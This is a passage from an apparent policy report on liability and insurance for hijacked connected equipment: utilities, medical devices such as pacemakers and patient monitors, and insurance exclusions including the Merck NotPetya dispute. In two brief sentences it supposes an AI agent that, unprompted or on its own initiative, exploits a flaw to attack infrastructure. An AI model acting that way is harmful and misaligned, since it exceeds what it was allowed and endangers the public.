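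A utility may escape liability even when it has been grossly negligent. New York's courts found the electricity company Con Edison grossly negligent over the blackout of 1977. But in 1985 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on his building's unlit stairs. The landlord, not the tenant, bought the electricity for the stairs, and the court feared that a wider duty would lead to almost unlimited claims.

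Public ownership is another barrier to compensation. Minnesota limits a city's liability to $500,000 per claimant and normally $1.5 million per incident. If a hijacked city pump did $6 million of damage to 20 houses, the owners would together recover a quarter of it. They might recover nothing if a court decided that the city had chosen, as a matter of policy, to spend its budget on other things, because cities are often immune from liability for such choices.

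English homeowners are in a much better position. Under section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991, a water company is liable for damage from an escape of water, "however caused", from one of its pipes. If a hijacker burst a main by changing the pressure, the company would have to pay even if its security was excellent. The section covers only pipes, so it might not apply to an overflowing tank.

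A utility may also pass the compensation it owes on to its customers, if its regulator agrees. The effect on security depends on whether it can pass on the cost of precautions too. In the earlier example, a €150,000 precaution avoids €250,000 of expected harm a year. If customers would pay 60 per cent of any compensation but none of the precaution, the precaution saves the utility only €100,000, so the utility does not buy it. If they would pay 60 per cent of both, the precaution costs the utility €60,000 and still saves it €100,000, so it is worth buying. Regulators should therefore let utilities recover the cost of sensible security from customers, but not compensation for hijacks that such security would have prevented. California's regulator took a similar approach in 2017, when it refused to make customers pay $379 million for fires that it blamed on a utility's poor management.

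### Are the fines enough?

Opponents of a new rule can argue that utilities already pay for security under these regimes, so liability would only add legal costs and leave small utilities less money for firewalls. Supporters can reply that fines are too small and too rare to matter to a large company.

British enforcement figures support the second view. Regulators had issued no fines by the time of a 2022 government review, according to Pinsent Masons. Linklaters then used freedom of information requests to examine 2021 to 2024 and found no meaningful enforcement, though serious incidents were increasing every year. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) reports that the regulator, which oversees digital infrastructure, had issued no enforcement or penalty notices since the rules began. For drinking water, Defra, the environment ministry, identified only one formal action after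 an incident, in 2021.

The rules may have some effect even if regulators issue few fines. The UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* found that organisations had spent more on security and improved their policies, and that 61 operators of essential services had plans to reduce their weaknesses. The evidence is limited because the survey had only 82 responses, a 14 per cent response rate, and organisations with something to hide were probably less likely to answer. The review could not determine whether the rules had reduced the number of incidents, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

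A higher maximum fine may not help much by itself. Suppose a company with a turnover of £2 billion could install a protection for £3 million a year, and without it has a 1 per cent chance each year of receiving the maximum fine. The expected fine is £170,000 a year at the present maximum and would be £800,000 under the Bill, still far below the cost of the protection. Even under the Bill, the chance of the maximum fine would have to rise to almost 4 per cent a year before the protection was worth buying.

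Now suppose the protection would cut the yearly risk of a £400 million hijack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A company liable for all the harm would save £4 million a year and would buy it even if the regulator had few inspectors. But if half the harm were outage losses that nobody could claim, the company would save only £2 million a year and might not buy the protection. Fines are therefore most useful for harm spread too thinly for lawsuits. Regulators need enough staff to impose them, which a House of Lords committee called for in November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

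Linklaters suggests that weak enforcement may be a good thing. In its experience, an investigation during an attack draws attention away from recovery and makes companies less frank with the regulator. The firm advises such companies, so it has direct knowledge of the problem but also a reason to sympathise with them. The government's review likewise found signs that some organisations were reluctant to report incidents because they feared fines.

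Liability would probably make this worse, since claimants as well as regulators could use anything a company admits. The law could reduce the problem by protecting what a company tells government experts when it asks for help, as the American reporting law does, while still giving victims the machine's logs.

### Which operators, and is compliance a defence?

The strict liability proposed earlier for large utilities should also cover pipeline operators and local electricity networks, which the American grid standards mostly leave out. It should override tariff clauses that limit claims for injuries and property damage, but limits on claims for ordinary outage losses can stay.

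Public ownership should not exempt a large utility from liability. A city that runs one should have to insure it, and the limit on compensation should be at least as high as the insurance coverage. The objection that lawsuits would drain small utilities' budgets is strongest for small water utilities in the United States, which have no federal security standard to follow and little money for a legal defense.

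Compliance should not be a complete defence for a large operator. A company could fully meet the American grid standards and still lose control of a low-impact substation, because the standards are less strict there. An auditor also checks only some of the equipment on a particular date. If compliance excused the company, the neighbours would bear the losses caused by gaps in the standards, and the company would have little reason to do more than they required. Compliance could still count in the company's favour if a court was considering punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

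A small utility should pay only if it omitted a basic precaution, and it needs more certainty about which precautions count. If it has changed its default passwords, removed its controllers from the public internet and done everything else on a short official list, it should not have to pay just because a court later thinks of another precaution.

A breach of a security rule should count against any operator if following the rule would probably have stopped the hijack. The regulator should then have to give the victim its findings about the breach, under a confidentiality order if the weakness has not been fixed.

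## Medical devices: security checked before sale

A hijacked infusion pump could give a fatal dose of a drug, and a hijacked pacemaker could pace the heart wrongly. In the United States, a regulator checks the security of these devices before manufacturers may sell them. Its approval can stop an injured patient from suing the manufacturer, so medical devices show what might happen if security approval replaced liability for cars or robots.

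### What section 524B requires

Congress added the security requirements to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022 as section 524B, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. The requirements are binding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies them in nonbinding guidance, the latest version of which is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026).

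The section applies to a "cyber device", which can connect to the internet, has features that could be vulnerable to attack, and contains software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised. The FDA interprets the ability to connect very broadly, so a Bluetooth radio or a USB port that technicians use only for servicing is enough.

The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale "in a reasonable time", including a procedure for disclosing them. The FDA recommends that the plan name the people responsible, set a timeline for releasing patches and estimate how fast the patches can reach devices in use.

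The manufacturer also needs processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Related systems include update servers, so the FDA can look for weaknesses like those in the carmakers' backends. The evidence should include an analysis of likely threats and the results of tests in which people try to break in, and should state how independent the testers were. The FDA also asks what would happen if an attacker reached many devices at once. In its example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together and the hospital has too few staff to watch every patient. The guidance recommends that compromising one device should never reveal the keys to others, a precaution the KARR car alarms lacked.

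After sale, the manufacturer must make patches available on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones. The section doesn't require anyone to install them.

Finally, the manufacturer must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) describes an FDA warning from December 2021 about a serious flaw in Log4j, a software component in many medical and other products. A hospital with these lists could search them for Log4j instead of asking every manufacturer whether its devices contain it.

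The FDA can refuse an inadequate application. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the requirements apply to applications made since 29 March 2023, and the agency stopped being lenient about missing information that October. It now puts applications for clearance, the lighter of the two main routes to market, on hold if the cybersecurity part is incomplete. If the information is complete but the security is poor, the FDA can find that the device is not "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer then cannot sell the device by that route, which may cost it far more than a fine.

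### Pacemakers, patient monitors and DNA sequencers

In August 2017, Abbott recalled pacemakers it had acquired with St. Jude Medical, including about 465,000 in American patients. FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) warned that an intruder could drain the battery or change the pacing. The intruder would have had to be nearby and highly skilled, according to ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from a US government security team.

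Under the recall, patients kept their pacemakers and could go to a clinic for a software update that took about three minutes. In earlier updates, 0.003 per cent of devices had stopped working completely, a rate equivalent to about 14 of the 465,000.

Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators in two years, and estimates that about a quarter of active devices had received the update. About 130 updates (0.032 per cent) had complications, and about 16 led to further surgery. An earlier patch for the home transmitters that communicate with the implants spread much faster because Abbott could send it remotely. Saxon, who chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, reports in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that the patch reached about 300,000 transmitters within two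 months, covering more than 80 per cent of actively monitored patients.

A patient who declined the update may have been acting reasonably. The update carried about a 1 in 25,000 risk of further surgery. If a fatal hijack is 100 times as bad as that surgery, the update is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of one by at least 1 in 2.5 million. This is a low threshold, so Abbott's advice to update was probably right, but nobody knew the real risk of a hijack. Making patients or doctors liable for a missed update would therefore be harder to justify than making a car's keeper liable for one.

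FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) gave a more serious warning on 30 January 2025. An intruder could take over the Contec CMS8000, which displays vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure, and corrupt its data. The same attack could affect every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. The monitor also had a hidden function that could let outsiders in, and it sent patient data outside the hospital once it was online. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* (2025) rated the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Although a monitor gives no treatment, a false reading could lead a nurse to give unnecessary treatment or miss an emergency.

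By July 2025, Contec had released a patch that removes the monitor's networking, so staff can read it only at the bedside. The FDA had authorised only wired connections, but knew that some monitors might be available with wireless connections. A check before sale therefore works only if the manufacturer sells the device that the regulator checked. That October, the FDA sent the company a warning letter, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), after an inspection of its site in China.

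In July 2025, the DNA-sequencer manufacturer Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it sold insecure systems to US government agencies between 2016 and 2023 and misrepresented their security. The settlement did not establish that the claims were true. A former employee brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf, and received $1.9 million.

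The government claimed to have paid for security it didn't get, so its case did not depend on a hack. The car owners in *Cahen* made a similar argument and lost, but they had no comparable statute. The Act applies only to federal money and does not compensate patients. Still, its rewards encourage employees to report weak security that a regulator might never find.

### Whether a hijack has harmed a patient

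There is no publicly confirmed case of a hijacked medical device injuring or killing a patient. Menon counts 18 FDA cybersecurity warnings between June 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths. This is only moderately reassuring, because a hijack may be hard to notice. In one of the cases, involving GE Healthcare's monitoring equipment, an attack could have looked like normal network traffic. Doctors may also have no reason to suspect a device such as a pump when a very ill patient dies.

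Attacks on hospitals' ordinary computers have been linked to more harm than attacks on medical devices. In 2020, a ransomware attack led a German hospital to divert a patient who later died, though prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test during an attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a death. A rule for hijacked medical devices would not cover either case, because no intruder took control of a device.

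### When approval blocks a claim

The FDA requires full premarket approval for the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers. The manufacturer has to show that they are safe and effective. For clearance, a shorter review, the manufacturer usually only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court has cited old estimates of about 1,200 hours of review for an approval and 20 for a clearance.

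A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a cleared pacemaker component, because clearance had imposed few requirements specific to its design. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a fully approved balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The court ruled 8–1 that federal law blocked the state negligence and strict liability claims, because an award would impose a different requirement.

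A claim can survive if the state duty matches a federal one. A patient could argue, for example, that the manufacturer failed to release a patch that section 524B required. Courts disagree about how specific the federal requirement must be, and the section's phrase "as soon as possible" may not be specific enough.

Suppose intruders hijack one patient's approved pacemaker and another's cleared infusion pump. Their claims would probably fare as follows:

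| Claim | Approved pacemaker | Cleared pump |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer should have chosen a more secure design | Blocked | Usually allowed |
| The manufacturer failed to release a required patch | Possibly allowed | Usually allowed |
| The hospital ignored a security warning | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |

The patient whose life depends on the device may therefore have the weaker claim. Approval can apparently block a claim even if the FDA paid little attention to the device's security, as may have happened before the agency issued its first guidance on premarket cybersecurity in 2014. A state could not solve this with its own hijack-liability rule, because strict liability for the device would also count as a state requirement. Congress could solve it, but a 2009 bill to reverse *Riegel* failed.

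European patients have a better claim, since compliance with safety rules is no general defence under the EU's product liability law. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice allowed compensation for necessary surgery to replace a device from a potentially defective group, without proof that the particular device was faulty. The ruling might help patients if only surgery could remove a security flaw, but it would not have helped in a case like Abbott's, where the FDA advised against routine replacement.

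### Should approval replace liability?

The best argument for *Riegel* is that a regulator can consider every patient, while a jury sees only the one the device injured. A stronger login on a pacemaker might keep out an intruder, but also an emergency doctor who has never met the patient. Juries in different states could weigh those risks and reach contradictory answers. Liability could also raise prices or keep a useful device off the market.

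However, security can become outdated faster than most other parts of a design. When the FDA approves a device in 2026, it cannot account for an attack discovered in 2029. The FDA also relies heavily on the manufacturer's own tests, and federal law gives injured patients no damages claim to replace the one that *Riegel* blocks.

Suppose a manufacturer finds a flaw after approval that creates a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack on 50 patients, with harm of $4 million to each. The expected harm is $2 million a year, and a fix costs $500,000. A manufacturer liable for the harm would fix the flaw, but one that nobody can sue would save no compensation by doing so. Patients would then have to rely on the FDA and the manufacturer's concern for its reputation.

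Letting approval block claims would be even harder to justify for cars and robots, because vehicle approval involves testing only a sample and many robot manufacturers are allowed to assess their own machines. Approval should block a claim only if the regulator considered the missing precaution and rejected it for a good reason, such as emergency access. Even then, victims should have another source of compensation. The United States took a similar approach to vaccines in 1986, when it restricted lawsuits but created a compensation programme.

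American law on cars already preserves most injury claims, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety systems. This exception is narrower and more sensible than the one in *Riegel* because it depends on what the regulator decided.

### Old devices in hospitals

Section 524B does little about equipment that hospitals already own. In 2022, the FBI warned that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. It cited a finding that 53 per cent of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities, though the finding came from a company that sells hospital security. The Contec monitor had been on the market since about 2005, according to Englert, who writes about medical-device security.

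The FDA keeps its general authority over the safety of older devices. If a manufacturer changes an older device in a way that requires a new application, section 524B applies to that application. This could discourage manufacturers from improving old devices, although the FDA asks for less information if the change is unlikely to affect security.

Some old devices cannot be made secure. In 2019, Medtronic recalled 11 models of insulin pump because no update could fix their security flaw. An intruder could have changed the settings so that the pump gave too much insulin or none.

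The manufacturer is usually the only party that can prevent a hijack before anyone discloses the flaw. After a warning, the hospital can often do more, such as putting old devices on a separate network, disconnecting those that don't need to be online and replacing the worst. A hospital that left a Contec monitor online long after January 2025 without a good reason would be hard to excuse. But disconnecting monitors on the day of the warning could be dangerous if nurses relied on a central screen, so the hospital needs time to find replacements or more staff.

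The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users in advance when support will end and have a process for transferring the risks to them. This helps hospitals plan their purchases, but it shouldn't end the manufacturer's liability for a flaw that existed at sale, because a patient at home can hardly take over the security of an insulin pump.

### The five questions

| Question | Implants and home devices | Hospital devices |
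|---|---|---|
| How much harm can a hijack do? | Death of the user, and possibly of many users if a shared server fails | Death of one patient, or several if an attacker reaches a whole ward |
| Who could have prevented it? | Almost always the manufacturer | The manufacturer, and the hospital once it knows of the flaw |
| Who can pay? | Large manufacturers; an injured patient gains nothing from owner liability | Large manufacturers, and hospitals with insurance |
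| Can the victim prove it? | Often with difficulty, especially after a radio attack | Sometimes, if the device and the network kept logs |
| What does existing law leave uncovered? | In the United States, many claims over fully approved devices | Injuries where the device was sound and the hospital careful |

The rule should cover medical devices whose hijacking could kill or seriously injure a patient, with the manufacturer as the main defendant. A hospital should pay if it ignored a warning and had a safe way to act on it. Patients should never be liable for the hijacking of their own devices. In the United States, the rule could apply to manufacturers of fully approved devices, including pacemakers, only if Congress passed a law allowing it.

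## Insurance for physical damage from hijacked equipment

After a serious hijack, many owners and manufacturers could compensate the victims only if they were insured. An uninsured utility worth £50 million that owed £1 billion would go bankrupt, and its victims would share what was left.

Insurance can also remove the reason to take care. The gateway for the remotely controlled valve cost £6,000 a year and cut the expected loss by £10,000. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges the same premium with or without the gateway, the utility saves nothing by buying it. An excess, the part of each loss that the customer bears, would make the gateway worth buying only if it were at least 60 per cent of every loss. A premium discount of more than £6,000 would work better, but the insurer would have to know that the utility had the gateway.

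Motor insurance provides some evidence that being insured makes people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance led to more road deaths, apparently for this reason.

### One fire and four policies

Suppose an intruder hijacks an electric van parked at a warehouse and makes its battery catch fire. The fire destroys the warehouse, spreads to a neighbour's house and burns a passer-by. The firm that owns the van and the warehouse has four policies.

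Suppose hijacked equipment damages a warehouse, and the owner's property policy covers "all risks of physical loss" without mentioning hacking. The insurer probably has to pay, although it did not consider hacking when it set the premium. Insurers call this silent cyber, meaning cover for cyber-caused loss under a policy that neither expressly grants nor excludes it.

The firm's general liability policy covers what the firm owes to other people. It may not mention hacking either, but such policies usually exclude vehicles, so the insurer would refer the neighbour and the passer-by to the motor insurer. The motor insurer might reply that a parked van is not in use. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 2019, in a case about a car that caught fire after standing in a private garage for more than a day.

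The cyber policy may pay the least, although it sounds the most suitable. It typically covers the cost of investigating the attack, restoring data and replacing lost income, but excludes damage to buildings. Hinton (2026), in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, quotes the broker WTW as saying that cover for bodily injury is "customarily limited to mental anguish and emotional distress". If hijacked equipment burned a passer-by, the insurer might therefore cover her emotional distress but not her physical injuries.

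### How insurers ended the silence

Silent cyber worried regulators because insurers could owe large sums for a risk they had never priced. In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, told them to reduce this unintended exposure. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, followed in July, when *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) announced that every policy would have to either grant or exclude cyber cover. The requirement applied to property policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, with liability policies and reinsurance to follow in 2020 and 2021.

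Customers gained certainty, but many of them lost cover. The main standard clauses treat physical damage from a hijack as follows:

| Clause | Main use | Physical damage from a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| LMA5400 | Property | Excluded, including fire and explosion |
| LMA5401 | Property | Excluded, along with damage from computer accidents |
| CL380 | Marine | Excluded if someone used a computer to inflict harm |
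| AVN 48B | Aviation | Excluded, unless the insurer restores the cover |

LMA5400 is the Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* of November 2019. It distinguishes a "cyber incident", such as an operator's error or a system failure, from a "cyber act", which is unauthorised, malicious or criminal. The insurer pays for a fire that results directly from a cyber incident, but not for one that results from a cyber act. The firm could therefore have claimed for its warehouse if a software error had set fire to the van, but it can't claim for a fire caused by the hijack. LMA5401, the *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, has no exception for fires.

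This reduced cover. *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), from the broker BMS, explains that the clauses in use since 2001 had still covered a fire or explosion caused by a computer virus. *Cyber Property Damage*, from the broker Lockton, says that most property policies now have cyber exclusions, and that insurers with their own wording usually exclude at least as much as LMA5400 does. Both brokers sell policies that fill the gap, but the wording of the clauses supports their description of it.

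LMA5400 could also affect victims, because it applies to a malicious act involving any computer system, whether it belongs to the customer "or any other party". If the neighbour's house insurance used this wording, her insurer could refuse to pay because somebody had hacked the van next door. A claim against the van's owner would then matter much more to her than it would after an ordinary fire.

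CL380, the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (2003), excludes loss from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". This exclusion plainly applies to a hijack, though BMS says people still argue about whether it applies to accidents.

AXA's aviation clause, *War, Hi-Jacking and other Perils Exclusion Clause AVN 48B* (2003), excludes "any malicious act", which would include taking over a drone from the ground. Its paragraph on hijacking would not apply, because it covers only acts by people on board the aircraft.

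Liability insurance matters most for a hijack-liability rule because it pays what a defendant owes. It may also be less likely to exclude cyber losses. An older review by the Lloyd's Market Association found cyber exclusions in most classes that cover physical damage but few in general liability, according to Intelligent Insurer's *LMA report finds widespread use of cyber exclusions in many classes*. This pattern has probably changed since. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2025) offers wordings that range from full cover to full exclusion, so a legislator cannot assume that a defendant with liability insurance is covered for a hijack.

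### Merck and attacks by states

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It infected about 10,000 machines at the pharmaceutical company Merck within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Merck's property policies expressly counted the corruption of data as physical damage and had total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultants had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for the attack.

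The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021, reasoning that insurers had known about state cyberattacks for years without changing their wording, so Merck could expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. The appeal court agreed in May 2023, when eight insurers were still disputing $699,475,000, just under 40 per cent of the cover. Neither court had to decide whether Russia was behind the attack. New Jersey's supreme court agreed to hear the case, but Merck settled in January 2024, just before the argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential.

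Merck's victory will not help many later victims, because insurers have since changed their exclusions, as the trial court said they could have done years earlier. Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) compares four model clauses. The strictest excludes every cyber operation by a state. The other three exclude operations that form part of a war, retaliation between certain states, and operations that make a state an "impacted state". A state is "impacted" if an operation does major harm to its defence, or to its functioning by disrupting essential services such as health care or utilities.

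The hijack of one small town's pump would hardly make the United States an impacted state, so an insurer using one of the three milder clauses would probably still have to pay. A hijack that blacked out half the country would be excluded, even though Buterin's rule for catastrophes needs insurance to cover harm on that scale.

Someone must also determine who carried out the attack. Some versions of the clauses have no procedure for this, and the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) notes that insurers using them must tell Lloyd's how they expect to attribute attacks. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the customer should benefit from any doubt. Victims could still wait a long time, as suggested by the slow search for the culprits in the July 2026 water attacks.

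### Cars and drones

Victims are best protected where insurance is compulsory. EU law stops a motor insurer from refusing to pay an injured person because the driver was unauthorised, although a country can have a guarantee fund pay for accidents with stolen cars instead. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed insurers very few other exclusions against victims, so a cyber exclusion would probably fail too. But the insurer pays only if somebody it insures is liable, so compulsory insurance doesn't solve the German pedestrian's problem with the unauthorised-use exception. American minimum cover can also be very low. California, for example, requires only $30,000 for one injured person.

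Drone insurance shows how a law can restore cover that a standard clause removes. The policy issued with Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty's *Cover Note* (2019), for British commercial drones under 20 kilograms, deleted the words "on board" from AVN 48B, the standard aviation exclusion for war and hijacking, so that the hijack exclusion also applied to remote takeovers. An endorsement then deleted that exclusion and most of the others, as the EU's insurance regulation for aircraft required. The operator had at least £1 million of cover for injury to other people and damage to their property. In a sample schedule, insurance for an hour's flight over central London cost £11.76 including tax.

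Other terms of the policy also affected cover for hijacks. Cover normally ended if the drone left a set area, but not if force majeure carried it out. The insurer could not reject a claim because of unauthorised use if the operator had taken reasonable precautions against such use. Radio interference was excluded unless it led to a crash or similar emergency, so injuries from a jammed drone that fell on someone would have been covered. However, the restored cover had one limit for the whole year. If a first hijack used it up, victims of a second that year would have had to rely on the operator's own money.

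Aviation insurers have generally been more willing than property insurers to cover losses caused by software. WTW's *Aviation software clauses* (2022) reports that aviation insurers had so far used only one of a set of new model clauses, AVN139, which confirms that existing cover extends to such losses. A data clause published by AXA likewise keeps cover for injury and damage from an aircraft accident.

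In the United States, the federal aviation regulator does not require drone insurance, though some states do, according to Covington's *Insurance Considerations Amid Increased Use of Drones* (2021). A business's general policy may not cover its drones, because many such policies exclude aircraft, according to Insurance Journal's *Insuring Commercial Drones* (2021). After a wedding photographer's drone blinded a guest in one eye, a federal court in California let the insurer rely on this exclusion, although the photographer had not opposed the insurer's motion.

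### Robots and AI exclusions

A household's liability insurance would pay little after a robot hijack. A careful household usually owes nothing, so its insurer would have nothing to cover. Even if the law made the household strictly liable, the policy would normally exclude injuries to people who live there, who are the most likely victims. For damage to the home, the Lloyd's Market Association has published two cyber exclusions for household and small commercial policies, one complete and one limited.

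Businesses can buy policies written for AI and robots, but the market is new. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* describes PONTAAI, a product from Relm Insurance that covers bodily injury and property damage. PONTAAI does not cover the full chain of liability, which may include the robot's maker, the software developer and the business using the robot. Insurers also have few past claims to work from, and the same robot may be much riskier in one warehouse than in another.

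*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that AI systems that act on their own do not fit neatly into cyber, professional or product liability insurance. Hijacked robots add another difficulty, because nobody may know why the robot moved. Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream monitors connected vehicles and is expanding into robots, told Hinton that a hack, faulty software and a wrong setting can cause the same damage but fall under different policies. Levy sells the monitoring that would identify the cause, but he is surely right that an insurer will ask what it was. A rule that makes one company liable whatever the cause would keep the victim out of this dispute and leave the insurers to resolve it.

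Some insurers are excluding AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The definition includes models that write code, so an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies when an intruder used a model to write the attack, even if the hijacked machine contained no AI. No court seems to have decided this. If a hijack-liability rule applied only to AI hijackers, as Buterin proposed, such a clause might remove cover in every case where the rule applied.

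### Industrial plants

A plant owner with LMA5400 in its property policy has to buy back the missing cover. BMS cites an attack on a German steel mill, in which intruders took over the control systems and caused what a government report called massive damage, as a loss the new exclusions would leave uninsured. It describes three products:

- A cyber policy can expressly include physical damage. This costs the most but is the clearest.
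- A write-back policy covers what a particular exclusion removed. It may have exclusions of its own, and it pays only after the property insurer has refused.
- A "difference in conditions" extension to a cyber policy also waits for the property insurer to refuse. It is cheaper than the first option, but a factory may need money to rebuild long before two insurers have finished corresponding.

Such cover is becoming easier to find. The site that published Hinton's article reports that the insurer CFC has added property damage to a $30 million cyber product. That would be enough for most waterworks, but not for a chemical plant that could do $100 million of harm. These products mainly insure the plant's own buildings, so an owner can be fully insured for its own loss and have no cover for its neighbours' losses. A legislator who wants neighbours to receive compensation therefore has to require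 liability cover for hijacks.

### When one flaw causes every claim

Insurance works by pooling risks. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down, though not which ones. Pooling fails if one flaw can cause thousands of claims at once, as in a fleet hijack. Insurers call this accumulation, and even a slight correlation between claims is enough to cause it.

Let σ be the standard deviation of one customer's yearly claims, n the number of customers, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the average claim is

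σ√((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

If claims are independent, the correlation between them (ρ) is zero, and for an insurer with 10,000 customers the average claim per customer has a standard deviation of only 0.01σ, where σ is the standard deviation for a single customer. If ρ is just 0.01, that rises to about 0.1σ. Adding another 990,000 customers would reduce it by only about half a per cent, because the risk that comes from correlation does not shrink as the number of customers grows. The insurer therefore has to hold more capital, charge more or limit what it pays for one event.

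In the best-known published scenario, *Business Blackout* (2015) by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, malware takes control of generators in the north-eastern United States and damages 50 of them, causing a blackout that affects 93 million people. *Business Blackout* puts the loss to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version, and insurance claims at $21 billion to $71 billion. Insurers would therefore have paid less than a tenth of the loss even before the exclusions of 2019 and 2023. The study describes the scenario as improbable but technically possible, and its economic figures depend heavily on how long the power stays off.

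Excluding state attacks does not solve the problem because, as Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* concedes, systemic risk does not come only from states. A criminal, or an AI agent that nobody told to attack anything, could exploit the same flaw in a carmaker's servers and cause just as many claims.

### Public reinsurance and guarantee funds

A state can pay first and collect the money later, which a private insurer can rarely do. If a fleet hijack caused €1 billion of harm, a public fund could borrow that amount, compensate the victims and repay the loan through a levy of €50 million a year for 20 years, plus interest.

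Existing terrorism insurance schemes cover only some physical damage from hijacked equipment. Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, but only if the attacker is acting for an organisation that uses force to influence a government. The American scheme covers an attack only if the Treasury certifies that it was meant to coerce the public or the government. An attack by a gang seeking a ransom would not meet either definition, and an attack by an AI agent acting on its own initiative probably wouldn't either.

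Channon and Marson, of the universities of Exeter and Sheffield Hallam, proposed a compensation scheme for cars in *The liability for cybersecurity breaches of connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021). Insurers would fund an agreement to compensate victims of smaller hacks, much as British motor insurers already compensate people hit by uninsured drivers. A government-backed guarantee fund would pay for mass hacks. Victims would be compensated without having to wait for lawsuits between manufacturers and insurers to end.

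Channon and Marson defend their scheme partly because it would spare manufacturers a burden that could hold back driverless cars. This is the weak point in their case, because usually only the manufacturer can prevent a mass hijack, and it would have less reason to protect its servers if taxpayers bore the whole cost. The fund should pay victims quickly, but charge manufacturers according to their risk and recover what it can from any that were careless. With those conditions, public money seems justified for losses that no insurer would cover.

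### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance often expect insurers to act as private inspectors. American boiler insurers took on this role in the 1860s, inspecting their customers' boilers because an explosion cost them far more than an inspector.

The evidence for cyber insurance is less encouraging. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected more than 100 American policies for *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*. Many insurers charged a flat rate, while the more sophisticated ones adjusted the premium for the customer's security. The questionnaires contained little about suppliers, which would be a serious omission for a waterworks whose contractor installed the modem. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a study by MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) for the think tank RUSI, found that insurance had done little to improve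 security.

Soon afterwards, as ransomware claims rose, many insurers raised premiums sharply and refused customers who did not use a second login check. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their claims and found that organisations that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary functions, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. This suggests that insurers could set premiums according to at least some precautions, but it does not show that insurance caused anyone to take them. Careful companies may simply do everything better, and the questionnaires relied on customers' own answers.

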